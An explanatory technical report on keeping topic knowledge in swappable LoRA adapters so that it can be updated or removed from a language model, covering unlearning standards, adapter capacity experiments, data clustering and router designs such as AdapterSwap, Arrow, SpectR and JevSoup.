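# Updating or Removing One Topic in a Language Model with a Library of Adapters

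## What does it mean to keep one topic's knowledge in an adapter?

An adapter library is a collection of small add-ons, called adapters, to a single language model. Each adapter holds what training has extracted from one part of a body of text, while the weights of the underlying model, the base model, stay unchanged. The operator can delete, retrain or swap one adapter without changing the rest. Ordinary language models do not allow this, because of how engineers train them.

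### Why a topic has no place of its own

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers in a large model. During training, a program feeds the network batches of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) call the usual procedure dense training, in which every batch updates all the weights, whatever its source. Under dense training, the court opinions, medical papers, Amazon reviews and Reddit comments in their corpus would all update the same weights.

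*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why training on one source can't simply be reversed. Each update starts from the weights left by all earlier updates, so every update after a given document implicitly depends on it. Batches also arrive in random order, and a second run on the same data ends with different weights. For deep networks, there is no efficient way to measure what a single example contributed. If an engineer trains model A on one more document and obtains model B, the only sure way to recover A is to load a copy saved beforehand.

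Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is not like a database, where a record has a location and can be erased there. "Removing" data from a model normally means training a new one without that data, which is often too expensive to consider for today's largest models.

### Who would want to take a topic out

One motive is legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and much of the text used to train language models comes from the open web. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted for public consultation in July 2026, the GDPR applies to such scraping whenever it involves processing personal data. Machine-learning researchers often assume that Article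 17 covers the trained model as well as the stored data, but Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still debated. Permission to use data can also lapse for other reasons. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) mentions The Stack, a large collection of source code. Programmers can opt out of its future versions, but opting out doesn't affect models trained on earlier ones.

Facts also become outdated. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* that a model's knowledge is largely fixed during its initial, general training. Further training on new material is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new material overwrites what the model learned earlier.

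The last motive is to control access to dangerous knowledge. The knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to build biological weapons, so withholding it from everyone also prevents a model from helping with vaccines. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) prefer to give different users different capabilities. Ideally, they would train a separate model for each type of user, but they consider that prohibitively expensive for the largest systems.

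These motives call for different tests. A data protection authority will ask whether the erased data still influences the system. A biosecurity team will care more about whether a determined user can recover the capability, and may not care which documents the capability came from.

### The adapter

The type of adapter that matters most here is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. It changes a weight matrix of the base model by adding a second matrix to it:

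W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W₀. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the addition. Training adjusts only A and B and leaves W₀ frozen. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. For an input x, the layer computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx. A compresses the k numbers of x into r numbers, and B expands those into d numbers, so the adapter's contribution to the layer's output depends on x only through those r numbers.

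An adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, B and A have 262,144 weights each, for a total of 524,288, or 3.1 per cent of the original. For a d by k matrix, an adapter of rank r has r(d + k) weights, so doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size. At rank 8, the same 4096 by 4096 matrix needs only 65,536 additional weights. A model contains many such matrices, and the engineer chooses which of them receive an adapter. Fleshman and colleagues used rank 64 on all linear layers of models with about seven billion parameters. They report that the share that needs retraining after a deletion is less than 0.1 per cent of the base model, but the formula gives roughly two per cent for those settings, which is still a small fraction.

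The operator swaps adapters by subtracting BA, which restores W₀, and adding a different product, B′A′. The operator needs to store the base model only once. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, would take up about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus adapters, against 35 terabytes as full copies. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, a review of the method, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) list among its main advantages that adapters are easy to swap and that freezing the base weights protects against forgetting.

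However, Hu and colleagues focused on tasks such as summarising conversations or turning questions into database queries, and a rank of one or two was enough for some of these. Storing facts places different demands on an adapter. Back and colleagues tested LoRA adapters as a memory for facts and found them useful alongside other methods but rarely sufficient alone.

### A library for a hospital

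Fleshman and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary hospital that wants one language model for all its staff. The hospital divides its documents by department into groups called clusters. It then trains one adapter on each cluster, all on top of the same base model, and this collection of adapters is its adapter library. A news archive might instead be divided by month, and an algorithm can also choose the clusters. Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, trained adapters on 256 tasks, grouped the tasks whose adapters had similar weights, and then trained one adapter per group.

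A component called the router chooses which adapter to use for each question. In AdapterSwap, it ranks the adapters by how well they match the question, and access rules keep it from choosing any that the user isn't permitted to use. For example, a cardiologist and a finance officer may both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on payments in patient records, but the finance officer can't use the patient adapter and gets an answer based on payroll and supply costs.

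Some questions concern two departments. For these, the system can merge several adapters, which means combining them into one update, for instance by taking a weighted average of their matrices. Merging can cause interference, the loss of one adapter's stored knowledge when another is active or merged with it.

If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital retrains the cardiology adapter without that patient's record. If the hospital sells a clinic and loses the right to the clinic's files, it deletes the adapter trained on them. When its price list changes, it retrains the finance adapter. None of these operations changes the base model, so they can update or remove only what was learned through the adapters. A base model trained on medical textbooks will still answer general questions about the heart after the cardiology adapter is deleted.

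### What counts as removed

The usual measure of whether a model has retained a text is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Fleshman and colleagues gave their models the first half of a web page and measured perplexity on the second half. With Meta's Llama-2-7B as the base model, the result was 2.4 when the router could choose any adapter and 15.2 when the adapter for that website was off limits.

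Whether 15.2 is high enough depends on what a model that had never read the page would score. After removal, the system should behave as if its developers had trained it without the data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines removal as perfect if the procedure produces the same probability distribution over models as training from scratch on the remaining data. The definition compares distributions because training is random, so two runs on identical data will produce different weights. An approximate version allows the two distributions to differ by a small fixed amount. Bourtoule and colleagues used essentially the same definition of perfect removal in 2019.

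Data filtering, which leaves the texts out of training altogether, is therefore the standard for judging every other method. A model that never saw the hospital's files might still guess some of their contents correctly from general knowledge, so a system that refuses every question about cardiology also fails the standard, by withholding too much.

Exact unlearning meets that standard by construction, because the deleted data played no part in computing anything that the served system uses. In a library, this applies to more than the adapter. Fleshman and colleagues fitted their router on sample documents from every cluster, so a strict deletion requires refitting the router too. Bogen and colleagues prefer the term "structural removal" to "exact" because they worry readers will take exactness to mean that nothing resembling the data can ever appear again. They write that a developer can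 remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and the model may still produce something that looks like Spiderman. The guarantee also covers only the documents that were deleted, and parts of the topic may remain in documents that nobody thought to list.

Post-hoc unlearning changes a trained model's weights to suppress material it has already learned. One common technique trains the model to raise its error on the unwanted text instead of lowering it. The survey *SoK* (2025) reports that true removal often means modifying all the parameters, that full erasure is hard to guarantee, and that many methods only keep the material out of the output. Roland and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples quickly restored what such methods had suppressed. Researchers therefore use relearning tests, in which they train a model briefly on a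 little of the removed material and check whether the knowledge returns faster than in a model that never had it.

Refusals and output filters are even further from removal, because they block some of a model's outputs but leave the capability in place. Similarly, when the router blocks the finance officer from using the patient adapter, the file remains on the server, and anyone who obtains the library can load it. That may be adequate for access control inside a hospital, but it would be a poor response to an erasure request.

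An update has to satisfy more conditions than a removal. The model must give the new facts, stop giving the old ones, and otherwise stay as it was. The second condition is vague because other facts follow from the old ones. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France must also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. The base model may also contain an older version of a fact that the adapter updates. The adapter then has to outweigh that version, and if the operator later deletes the adapter, the model will give the older version again.

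### How the idea developed

People wanted to remove data from trained models before large language models existed; Bogen and colleagues trace the idea to work on "decremental learning" more than two decades ago. SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues circulated in 2019 and published in 2021, trains separate models on separate shards of the data so that a deletion affects only one of them. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge this kind of sharding rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training pipeline and far more storage.

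In August 2021 the DEMix paper described a single language model with a separate, removable expert network for each of eight domains. The experts still shared other layers that had learned from all the domains, and Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing an expert does not guarantee full forgetting. LoRA had appeared two months earlier but was not designed for deletion. Earlier adapters were mostly extra layers inserted into the network, and Hu and colleagues found that these slowed a version of GPT-2 by 20 to 30 per cent on single short inputs. LoRA avoids this delay because the operator can add BA to the weights in advance.

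Adapter libraries followed from 2023. *AdapterSoup* (Chronopoulou, 2023) trained one adapter per domain and averaged the weights of selected adapters to handle unfamiliar domains. Ostapenko and colleagues also wanted better performance on new tasks. *AdapterSwap* (2024) instead used its library for deletion and access control.

More recent work builds the separation into the first training run. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), one run produces both a full model and a variant without the target knowledge. Roland and colleagues add a module for each sensitive topic. They don't rely on LoRA because, they say, it may lack the capacity to absorb what a model learns in pretraining, but their own experiment does not settle whether it does. With an 800-million-parameter model and about 40 million tokens per topic, LoRA adapters on a filtered base model retained and removed the topics about as well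 as the new modules did.

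## How much knowledge can one adapter hold?

Anyone building an adapter library has to decide how much text each adapter should learn, and at what rank. An adapter with too much to learn will lose facts, but an unnecessarily large cluster makes every deletion slower, because the operator has to retrain on everything else in it. Back and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested the limits of a single adapter before combining several.

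### Phone books and false facts

Back and colleagues used two base models of about eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and two kinds of material that neither model had learned in pretraining. One was a phone book of invented people. Each entry became a question and an answer, and a reply counted as correct only if it matched the phone number character for character. The other was CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", which tests whether an adapter can override what the base model has learned. The researchers trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, always for 1,500 steps with eight examples per step.

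Recall improved with rank, but by less at high ranks. At any fixed rank, recall stayed steady up to a certain load and then dropped sharply, and this drop came at lower loads for low-rank adapters. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) reports the same pattern for invented facts in Qwen3-8B and other model families, with error rates at high loads approaching that of random guessing.

Back and colleagues also measured efficiency by dividing the largest load an adapter could recall reliably by its number of weights. Efficiency peaked at low ranks, typically around 4, and then declined. They conclude that raising the rank as far as possible wastes resources. However, they tested loads only up to 20,000 tokens. Once an adapter reliably recalls that much, its measured load can't rise any further, so each doubling of the rank halves the measured efficiency regardless of how much more the adapter could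 hold.

### Counting in bits

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity with random sequences instead of facts. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information and has no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from memorisation. They added sequences until the total number of memorised bits stopped growing.

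On a very small base model, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39 bits per weight and a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40, compared with 3.95 when all of the model's weights were trained. Storage per weight rose with rank here, whereas Back and colleagues found that it fell beyond about rank 4. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more realistic base model, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.0 bits per weight and was still improving when training stopped.

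Counting the phone books in bits as well makes the two results easier to reconcile. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has nearly three million weights. A rank-2 adapter has twice as many, so at two bits per weight it could hold more than ten million bits. A text of 20,000 tokens contains at most about 340,000 bits, even if every token is picked at random from a vocabulary of 130,000. The low-rank adapters therefore failed at about three per cent of their theoretical capacity.

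The adapters were probably undertrained. Tan and colleagues trained for up to 256,000 steps, and their readings after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34 per cent lower. Thinking Machines Lab likewise found that adapters short of capacity learn less efficiently than a model whose weights are all trained, rather than hitting a fixed floor in their error. The saturation points that Back and colleagues report are best read as the amount an adapter of a given rank absorbs in a short training run, which is still useful to an operator who expects to retrain often.

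### Where the adapter sits

An adapter with the same number of weights can hold more in some parts of the network than in others. Language models of this type alternate attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In every setting Back and colleagues tried, adapters on the feed-forward layers alone beat adapters on the attention layers alone. Adapters also generally worked better in the first 16 of Llama's 32 layers than in the last 16, where they saturated earlier.

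Tan and colleagues compared adapters of nearly equal size and measured 3.06 bits per weight in feed-forward layers and 2.03 in attention layers. They point out that a feed-forward adapter changes the result at a position directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. Thinking Machines Lab found the same ranking when training models to follow instructions. Fleshman and colleagues put the adapters for their news archive on attention layers only, which on this evidence was the weaker choice.

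Restricting adapters to part of the network also made training unreliable for some of the low-rank phone-book adapters, so Back and colleagues used all layers in their main experiments.

### One large adapter or eight small ones

Back and colleagues then extended the phone book to 64,000 tokens. They trained one rank-32 adapter on the whole book and eight rank-4 adapters on 8,000 tokens each, so both setups had the same total number of weights. For each question, they told the system which of the eight to use. The small adapters remained highly accurate, while the large one performed poorly.

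Storage space can't explain this failure either, since a rank-32 adapter has room for more than a hundred times the information in the book. The experiment's listed settings are again 1,500 steps with eight examples each. If each small adapter was trained for that many steps, it saw each of its entries eight times as often as the large adapter did. A fairer comparison would train the large adapter eight times longer. The experiment is better evidence for giving each small cluster its own training run than for low rank itself. The advantage also depends on choosing the right adapter, and in another of their tests it disappeared when an automatic router made the choice.

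Fleshman and colleagues trained each adapter in AdapterSwap on more than 50 million tokens on average, some 800 times the length of the longest phone book. They noticed that smaller clusters tended to give lower perplexity, and suggest that this is because the adapter then has more weights per token.

An adapter can run out of room. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. With a rank-256 adapter, the model solved 22.4 per cent of a standard set of programming problems. Full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, reached about the same score after 4 billion tokens and 26.3 per cent after 20 billion. They also found that the change full fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix has a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. On much smaller sets of programming questions and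 answers, the rank-256 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning.

A rough calculation shows how much these experiments differ. It assumes that an adapter can store two bits per weight. It counts 3.9 bits per token for the web pages, which corresponds to the perplexity of 15.2 that Llama-2-7B scored without the right adapter, and one bit per token for the code, which is Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb for training text.

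| Experiment | Room in the adapter | Information in the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back and colleagues: phone book, 64,000 tokens, rank 32 | 175 million bits | at most 1 million bits | poor recall |
| Fleshman and colleagues: web pages, 50 million tokens, rank 64 | 320 million bits | about 200 million bits | low perplexity |
| Biderman and colleagues: code, 20 billion tokens, rank 256 | 1.3 billion bits | about 20 billion bits | worse than full fine-tuning |

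On these figures, one adapter could plausibly hold 50 million tokens, but a topic with billions of tokens would need a larger adapter or several. The estimates for the text are on the high side, because a model can learn a subject without memorising every word.

Biderman and colleagues also found that training an adapter harms the base model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning does. After the code training, the average score on tests of common sense and school science was 0.617 with the adapter and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, the difference almost vanished at rank 256. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters cause less forgetting even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can cause more at high learning rates. In a library, this damage lasts only while the adapter is switched on.

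### Predicting a page and answering a question about it

Fleshman and colleagues measured only perplexity on documents the adapters were trained on, and left question answering to future work. This is a weaker test than asking for a fact. When the model predicts the second half of a page, it is given all the correct text before each token, which makes most tokens easy to predict.

Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and one of them carries the fact that matters, such as the year a clinic opened. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If it gives the year a probability of only 0.01 and the other tokens stay at 0.9, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, even though the model has lost the fact. A question can also use wording that never appeared in the text, so a model that continues the original sentence correctly may still fail to answer it.

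In *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) call this problem the "perplexity curse", a name already in use. They trained one rank-16 adapter per document and tested it on QuALITY, which has four-way multiple-choice questions about articles of roughly 5,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B answered 27.8 per cent correctly without having seen the articles, and 27.0 per cent with adapters trained in the ordinary way, to predict each article's next token. Random guessing would give 25 per cent. On a second set of questions, about longer stories, the same kind of training helped somewhat. AdapterSwap's perplexity scores don't show whether its adapters can answer questions about their web pages.

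### What makes facts stick

Back and colleagues looked for better training material. Their PaperQA test has 450 questions about the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers from 0 to 10. They trained rank-16 adapters on the original text, on material GPT-4.1 generated from it, or on both.

| Training material | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
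| Original text | 3.19 | 4.59 |
| 40 questions with answers | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| 8 summaries and 40 questions | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| Original, 8 summaries, 4 rewrites and 40 questions | 6.82 | 5.61 |

Questions helped most for their length, followed by summaries and then rewrites. Back and colleagues acknowledge that some of that advantage may come from the test, which also consists of questions. Quality mattered too, since questions from GPT-4.1 worked better than those the smaller base models wrote. The operator of a library must keep track of which document the generated questions and summaries came from, because they contain the same facts and must be removed along with it.

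Caccia and colleagues changed the goal of training as well as the material. In their method, the base model first writes summaries and questions about a passage. One copy of the model, the teacher, then processes this generated text with the passage in its prompt. A second copy, the student, processes the same text with the adapter switched on but without the passage. Training adjusts the adapter to minimise

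KL(p(S | C) ‖ p_adapter(S)) + Σₗ ‖hₗ − h′ₗ‖₁ / ‖hₗ‖₁

where C is the passage and S the generated text. The first term measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The second compares their internal activations, hₗ for the teacher and h′ₗ for the student, at each layer l. The adapter thus learns to stand in for the passage.

This raised the score on QuALITY from 27.0 to 39.0 per cent. Most of the gain seems to come from the generated text. When Caccia and colleagues used a richer mix of text generated with stronger models, ordinary next-token training reached 36.6 per cent and distillation 40.0. Distillation also showed no consistent advantage in another study. Back and colleagues ran the method with Llama-3.1-8B and got 30.2 per cent on QuALITY, against 42.4 for their own adapters without distillation, although distillation did slightly better on the longer stories.

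Caccia and colleagues also trained a second adapter, shared by all documents, on the general skill of answering such questions. It scored 39.3 per cent alone and 59.1 per cent with the document adapters. The document adapters evidently held more knowledge than their scores had shown when they were used alone, so a low score on questions doesn't prove that an adapter contains little.

Distillation is slow because every document needs its own training run. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) replaces that run with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another network's weights. The hypernetwork turns a document into an adapter in less than a second. For long documents, the method splits the text into chunks, makes a rank-8 adapter for each and stacks them, so the total rank grows with the document's length.

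On a reading-comprehension test, a small Gemma model with these adapters achieved 82.5 per cent of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt. On a sample of 100 questions, the figure was 87 per cent, while ordinary distillation with 100 generated questions reached 65 per cent and took more than ten minutes per passage. The adapters also almost perfectly recalled a four-digit number hidden in up to 40,000 tokens of filler. A four-digit number contains only about 13 bits, so this result is weak evidence of how many facts one of these adapters can hold.

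If an adapter could be produced in under a second, updating a library that changes often would take almost no time. But Charakorn and colleagues first had to train the hypernetwork on a large collection of documents. If one of those documents later has to be removed, deleting its adapter is not enough for exact unlearning, because the hypernetwork that produces all the other adapters was also trained on that document.

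## How is the data divided, and how is the right adapter chosen?

The first step in building an adapter library is deciding which texts to group together. The grouping determines what the operator can later delete in one step, and it affects how easily the router can choose the right adapter.

### Owners, dates and subjects

The simplest way to divide the data is by ownership. In AdapterSwap, Fleshman and colleagues first group documents that the same people may read, so that the same access restriction can apply to the adapter trained on them. They then split any group that would take too long to retrain. This barely changes the library's total training time, because each extra adapter adds little overhead. Ostapenko and colleagues describe a stricter version for owners who can't pool their data, in which each owner trains an adapter on its own data and shares only the adapter.

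Fleshman and colleagues also divided news articles from 2020 by month of publication. A publisher can then add an adapter every month without changing the earlier ones. However, a story that ran all year is spread across twelve adapters, and readers seldom mention a month in their questions. The researchers didn't test this difficulty in the news experiment, because they measured performance on the first month's articles with that month's adapter already selected.

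If the documents carry no useful labels, a program can group them by content. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then picks K centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) found that such groups can replace human labels, at least for routing. Their router chooses among 48 adapters for different language tasks by comparing a query with sample questions. When the samples were grouped by task, the router reached 101.2 per cent of the score achieved by each task's own adapter. It can exceed 100 per cent because it combines related adapters. When k-means grouped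 the samples instead, the router reached 101.5 per cent with the best number of groups.

### Grouping data by the adapters it produces

Ostapenko and colleagues let the adapters themselves decide which data belongs together. They had trained adapters on pairs of tasks, first separately and then jointly. The more alike the two separate adapters were, the more the tasks gained from joint training. The measure of likeness was cosine similarity, which for two lists of weights a and b is

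cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Their method, model-based clustering (MBC), uses this as follows:

1. Train a separate adapter on each of 256 tasks, using 40 per cent of the training budget.
2. Write out each adapter's A and B matrices as one long list of numbers, and compress the lists.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives a table of 256 by 256 values.
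4. Run k-means on the table to sort the tasks into ten groups.
5. Pool the data in each group and train a new adapter on it with the remaining 60 per cent of the budget.

Only the ten new adapters go into the library. Ostapenko and colleagues tested the library on ten problem sets they had kept out of training, covering common sense, science, general reasoning and programming. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Averaged" means the system merged all the adapters with equal weight. Arrow is a router from the same paper.

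| Library | Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| 256 separate adapters, averaged | 64.8 | 61.9 |
| 256 separate adapters, chosen by Arrow | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 10 MBC adapters, averaged | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| 10 MBC adapters, chosen by Arrow | 67.4 | 63.9 |

MBC did best on both models, but most of the gain came from keeping each task in one group, and little came from grouping similar tasks together. In a shorter comparison on Phi-2, ten groups of randomly chosen examples scored 64.8 per cent, ten groups of randomly chosen whole tasks scored 66.4, groups based on embeddings scored 66.1, and MBC scored 66.7.

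### Helpful neighbours or likely requests

MBC pools data that is useful to learn together. An operator who expects deletions would rather pool data that is likely to be withdrawn at the same time, and these aims often conflict. With 256 tasks in ten groups, an average group contains about 26. If the owner of one dataset withdraws it, the operator must retrain the group's adapter on the other 25. The withdrawn dataset also helped determine the grouping, so a strict deletion would require repeating the clustering too.

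Grouping by subject can also scatter the material that one request covers. Suppose a patient has m documents, and each is equally likely to fall into any of K clusters. The expected number of adapters to retrain is

K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵐ)

For ten documents and ten clusters, that is 6.5 adapters. If the operator had kept each patient's documents together, it would be one.

The results for MBC suggest that dividing data to make deletion easier, rather than by similarity, lowers performance only slightly. The 256 separate adapters with Arrow came within 0.8 points of the best MBC result on Phi-2 and within 0.2 on Mistral. These tests measured skills, and practice on one kind of question can help with another. A library of facts probably loses even less when its clusters follow likely deletion requests, because learning one person's phone number doesn't help a model remember someone else's. An operator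 can still use similarity by dividing the data by owner first and then grouping related material within each owner's share.

The disadvantage is a larger number of adapters, many of them on neighbouring subjects, among which the router has to choose.

### AdapterSwap's router

For their main experiment, Fleshman and colleagues took pages from 21 websites in C4, a large collection of web text, and made each site a cluster. The sites included Booking.com, NPR, *Wired* and the journal publisher PLOS, and ranged from 10,630 to 85,647 pages. They trained one adapter per site, with ten passes over its pages, and repeated this for four base models: Falcon-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

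The router processes a query in three steps. First, an embedding model called SBERT turns the text into 768 numbers. Second, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) reduces these to a shorter list. LDA uses the known site of each sample page to find directions along which the sites lie far apart compared with the spread of pages within a site. With 21 sites, there are at most 20 such directions. Third, a Gaussian mixture model describes the sample pages as 21 overlapping clouds of points, each with its own centre and spread. The router ranks the adapters by how dense each cloud is at the query's position. Refitting the router when the operator adds an adapter takes little compute.

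The researchers tested the router with the first halves of web pages. Since each page belonged to one site, exactly one adapter was right.

| Base model | Right adapter ranked first | Right adapter in top three | Perplexity with the router's first choice | Perplexity with the right adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 77% | 93% | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma | 69% | 93% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2 | 81% | 95% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
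| Mistral | 75% | 93% | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Random guessing would put the right adapter first 5 per cent of the time. Much of the router's accuracy comes from LDA. When the researchers replaced it with principal components analysis, which keeps the directions along which pages vary most and ignores the site labels, accuracy fell to between 45 and 53 per cent. The router as described doesn't use the base model, so the range in accuracy from 69 to 81 per cent may be due more to differences between the test samples than between the models.

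The system can't simply load all three top-ranked adapters, because averaging them raised perplexity sharply, so the top-three figures are less reassuring than they look. Fleshman and colleagues suggest a separate component could choose among the candidates' outputs. The test was also favourable to the router, because half a web page contains many clues to its site, including layout and house style, whereas a user's question may be a single line.

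### Choosing without the documents

AdapterSwap's router needs sample documents from every cluster. An operator who downloaded the adapters from a public collection, or who has destroyed the documents, may not have these samples. Arrow can route without them because it needs only the adapters' weights.

It relies on the singular value decomposition, which rewrites an adapter's update as BA = USVᵀ. The columns of V, written v₁ to vᵣ, are perpendicular directions of length one, in order of how strongly the adapter amplifies an input along them. The first is therefore the input direction that produces the largest response:

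v₁ = the x of length 1 that maximises ‖BAx‖

Arrow stores v₁ for each adapter. If x is the network's internal representation of the current token, the adapter's score is

Arrow score = |v₁ · x|

The absolute value is necessary because −v₁ is an equally valid leading direction. Arrow assumes that training makes an adapter respond strongly to inputs like its own data. It repeats the choice for every token at every layer, so the model can use several adapters for a single sentence.

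Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SpectR*, object that one direction describes an adapter less and less well as its rank grows. Their score uses all r directions:

SpectR score = √((v₁ · x)² + … + (vᵣ · x)²)

For example, a token might give products of 0.5 and 0.1 with the directions of one rank-2 adapter, and 0.4 and 0.4 with those of another. Arrow scores the first adapter higher, by 0.5 to 0.4, but SpectR scores the second higher, by 0.57 to 0.51.

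Neither Arrow nor SpectR was very accurate at choosing the right adapter. Fleshman and Van Durme trained nine rank-8 adapters on tasks such as sorting news by topic, and had each router select four adapters per token. Depending on the base model, Arrow's four included the right adapter 48 to 50 per cent of the time and SpectR's 52 to 55 per cent. Four random picks would include it 44 per cent of the time. When only the first choice counted, Arrow was right 15 to 17 per cent of the time and SpectR 18 to 21 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for chance. Perfect accuracy was impossible because many tokens occur in every task. The models still answered fairly well. With SpectR, they averaged 80 to 87 per cent of the accuracy they reached with the right adapter, but merging all nine adapters without routing gave 80 to 86 per cent.

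SpectR is also slow for large libraries, because it multiplies every token's representation by part of every adapter. For n adapters of rank r and a representation of h numbers, it needs about 2nhr arithmetic operations per token at each layer, while Arrow needs about 2nh. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) combines the two. Arrow narrows the library to k candidates, and SpectR picks the best of them, which takes about 2h(n + rk) operations in total. With 1,000 adapters of rank 8 and 20 candidates, LAG needs 16 per cent more operations than Arrow, and SpectR alone needs eight times as many as Arrow.

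The LAG experiment comes closer to a library of knowledge. Fleshman and Van Durme trained one adapter on each of 1,000 Wikipedia articles, and five more on types of task such as fact checking and question answering. For every token, LAG picked one adapter of each kind. With LAG, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 92.1 per cent of the score it gets when given the right adapters, compared with 84.8 per cent using Arrow and 59.5 per cent with no adapters. On question answering, however, LAG scored 86.0 per cent, the same as the base model alone. Much of the improvement on other tasks seems to come from the task adapters. When a keyword search of the articles chose the knowledge adapter, the average was 62.6 per cent with no task adapter and 92.2 per cent when LAG added one.

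D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026) doubt that the strength of an adapter's response is the right signal, so in *LoRAWeaver* they use its direction. They pass sample texts through each adapter, store the average direction of its output, and choose the adapter whose output for the query best matches its stored direction. With 48 task adapters on Llama-2-7B, this scored 50.2 on average, against 48.2 for SpectR and 58.2 for always using the right adapter. The method again needs sample texts, though not many.

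A router can also choose adapters using written descriptions of them. *JevSoup* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each adapter a card that describes its purpose in plain language. A separate model, Jev, reads the query and the cards and returns a probability for each adapter. The system takes the two most probable adapters, removes the part of the second adapter's update that acts on the same inputs as the first, and merges them. An operator can write a card without keeping any training documents, and can correct it without retraining anything.

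Wang and colleagues tested 14 adapters on 19,477 multiple-choice questions. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, accuracy averaged over the tasks was 64.1 per cent without adapters, 72.7 with Arrow and 75.3 with JevSoup. Two adapters picked at random scored 72.4 per cent, so random choice achieved about three quarters of JevSoup's improvement over the base model. Adapters for related tasks probably teach some of the same things, such as how to answer a multiple-choice question. This kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a router would perform when only one adapter contains the fact.

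### When only one adapter has the answer

Back and colleagues tested that case with PaperQA, their set of questions about 15 machine-learning papers. They trained one adapter per paper and compared three arrangements. In the first, they specified which paper each question came from. In the second, an embedding model chose the paper whose text best matched the question. The third used a single adapter trained on all 15 papers.

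Perfect selection gave the best answers, but selection by embedding did worse than a single adapter trained on all the papers. The wrong adapter may be selected because a question such as "Which baseline did the method beat?" could fit any of the 15 papers, and its wording may not resemble the passage that answers it.

The break-even point is easy to calculate. Let a be the average score with the right adapter, b the score with a wrong one, and s the score of a single adapter trained on everything. A router that is right with probability p makes the division worthwhile only if

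p > (s − b) / (a − b)

If the right adapter scored 7 out of 10, a wrong one 2 and the single adapter 5, the router would have to pick the right adapter more than 60 per cent of the time for the library to beat the single adapter. The threshold is higher when wrong adapters are useless, as they tend to be for isolated facts.

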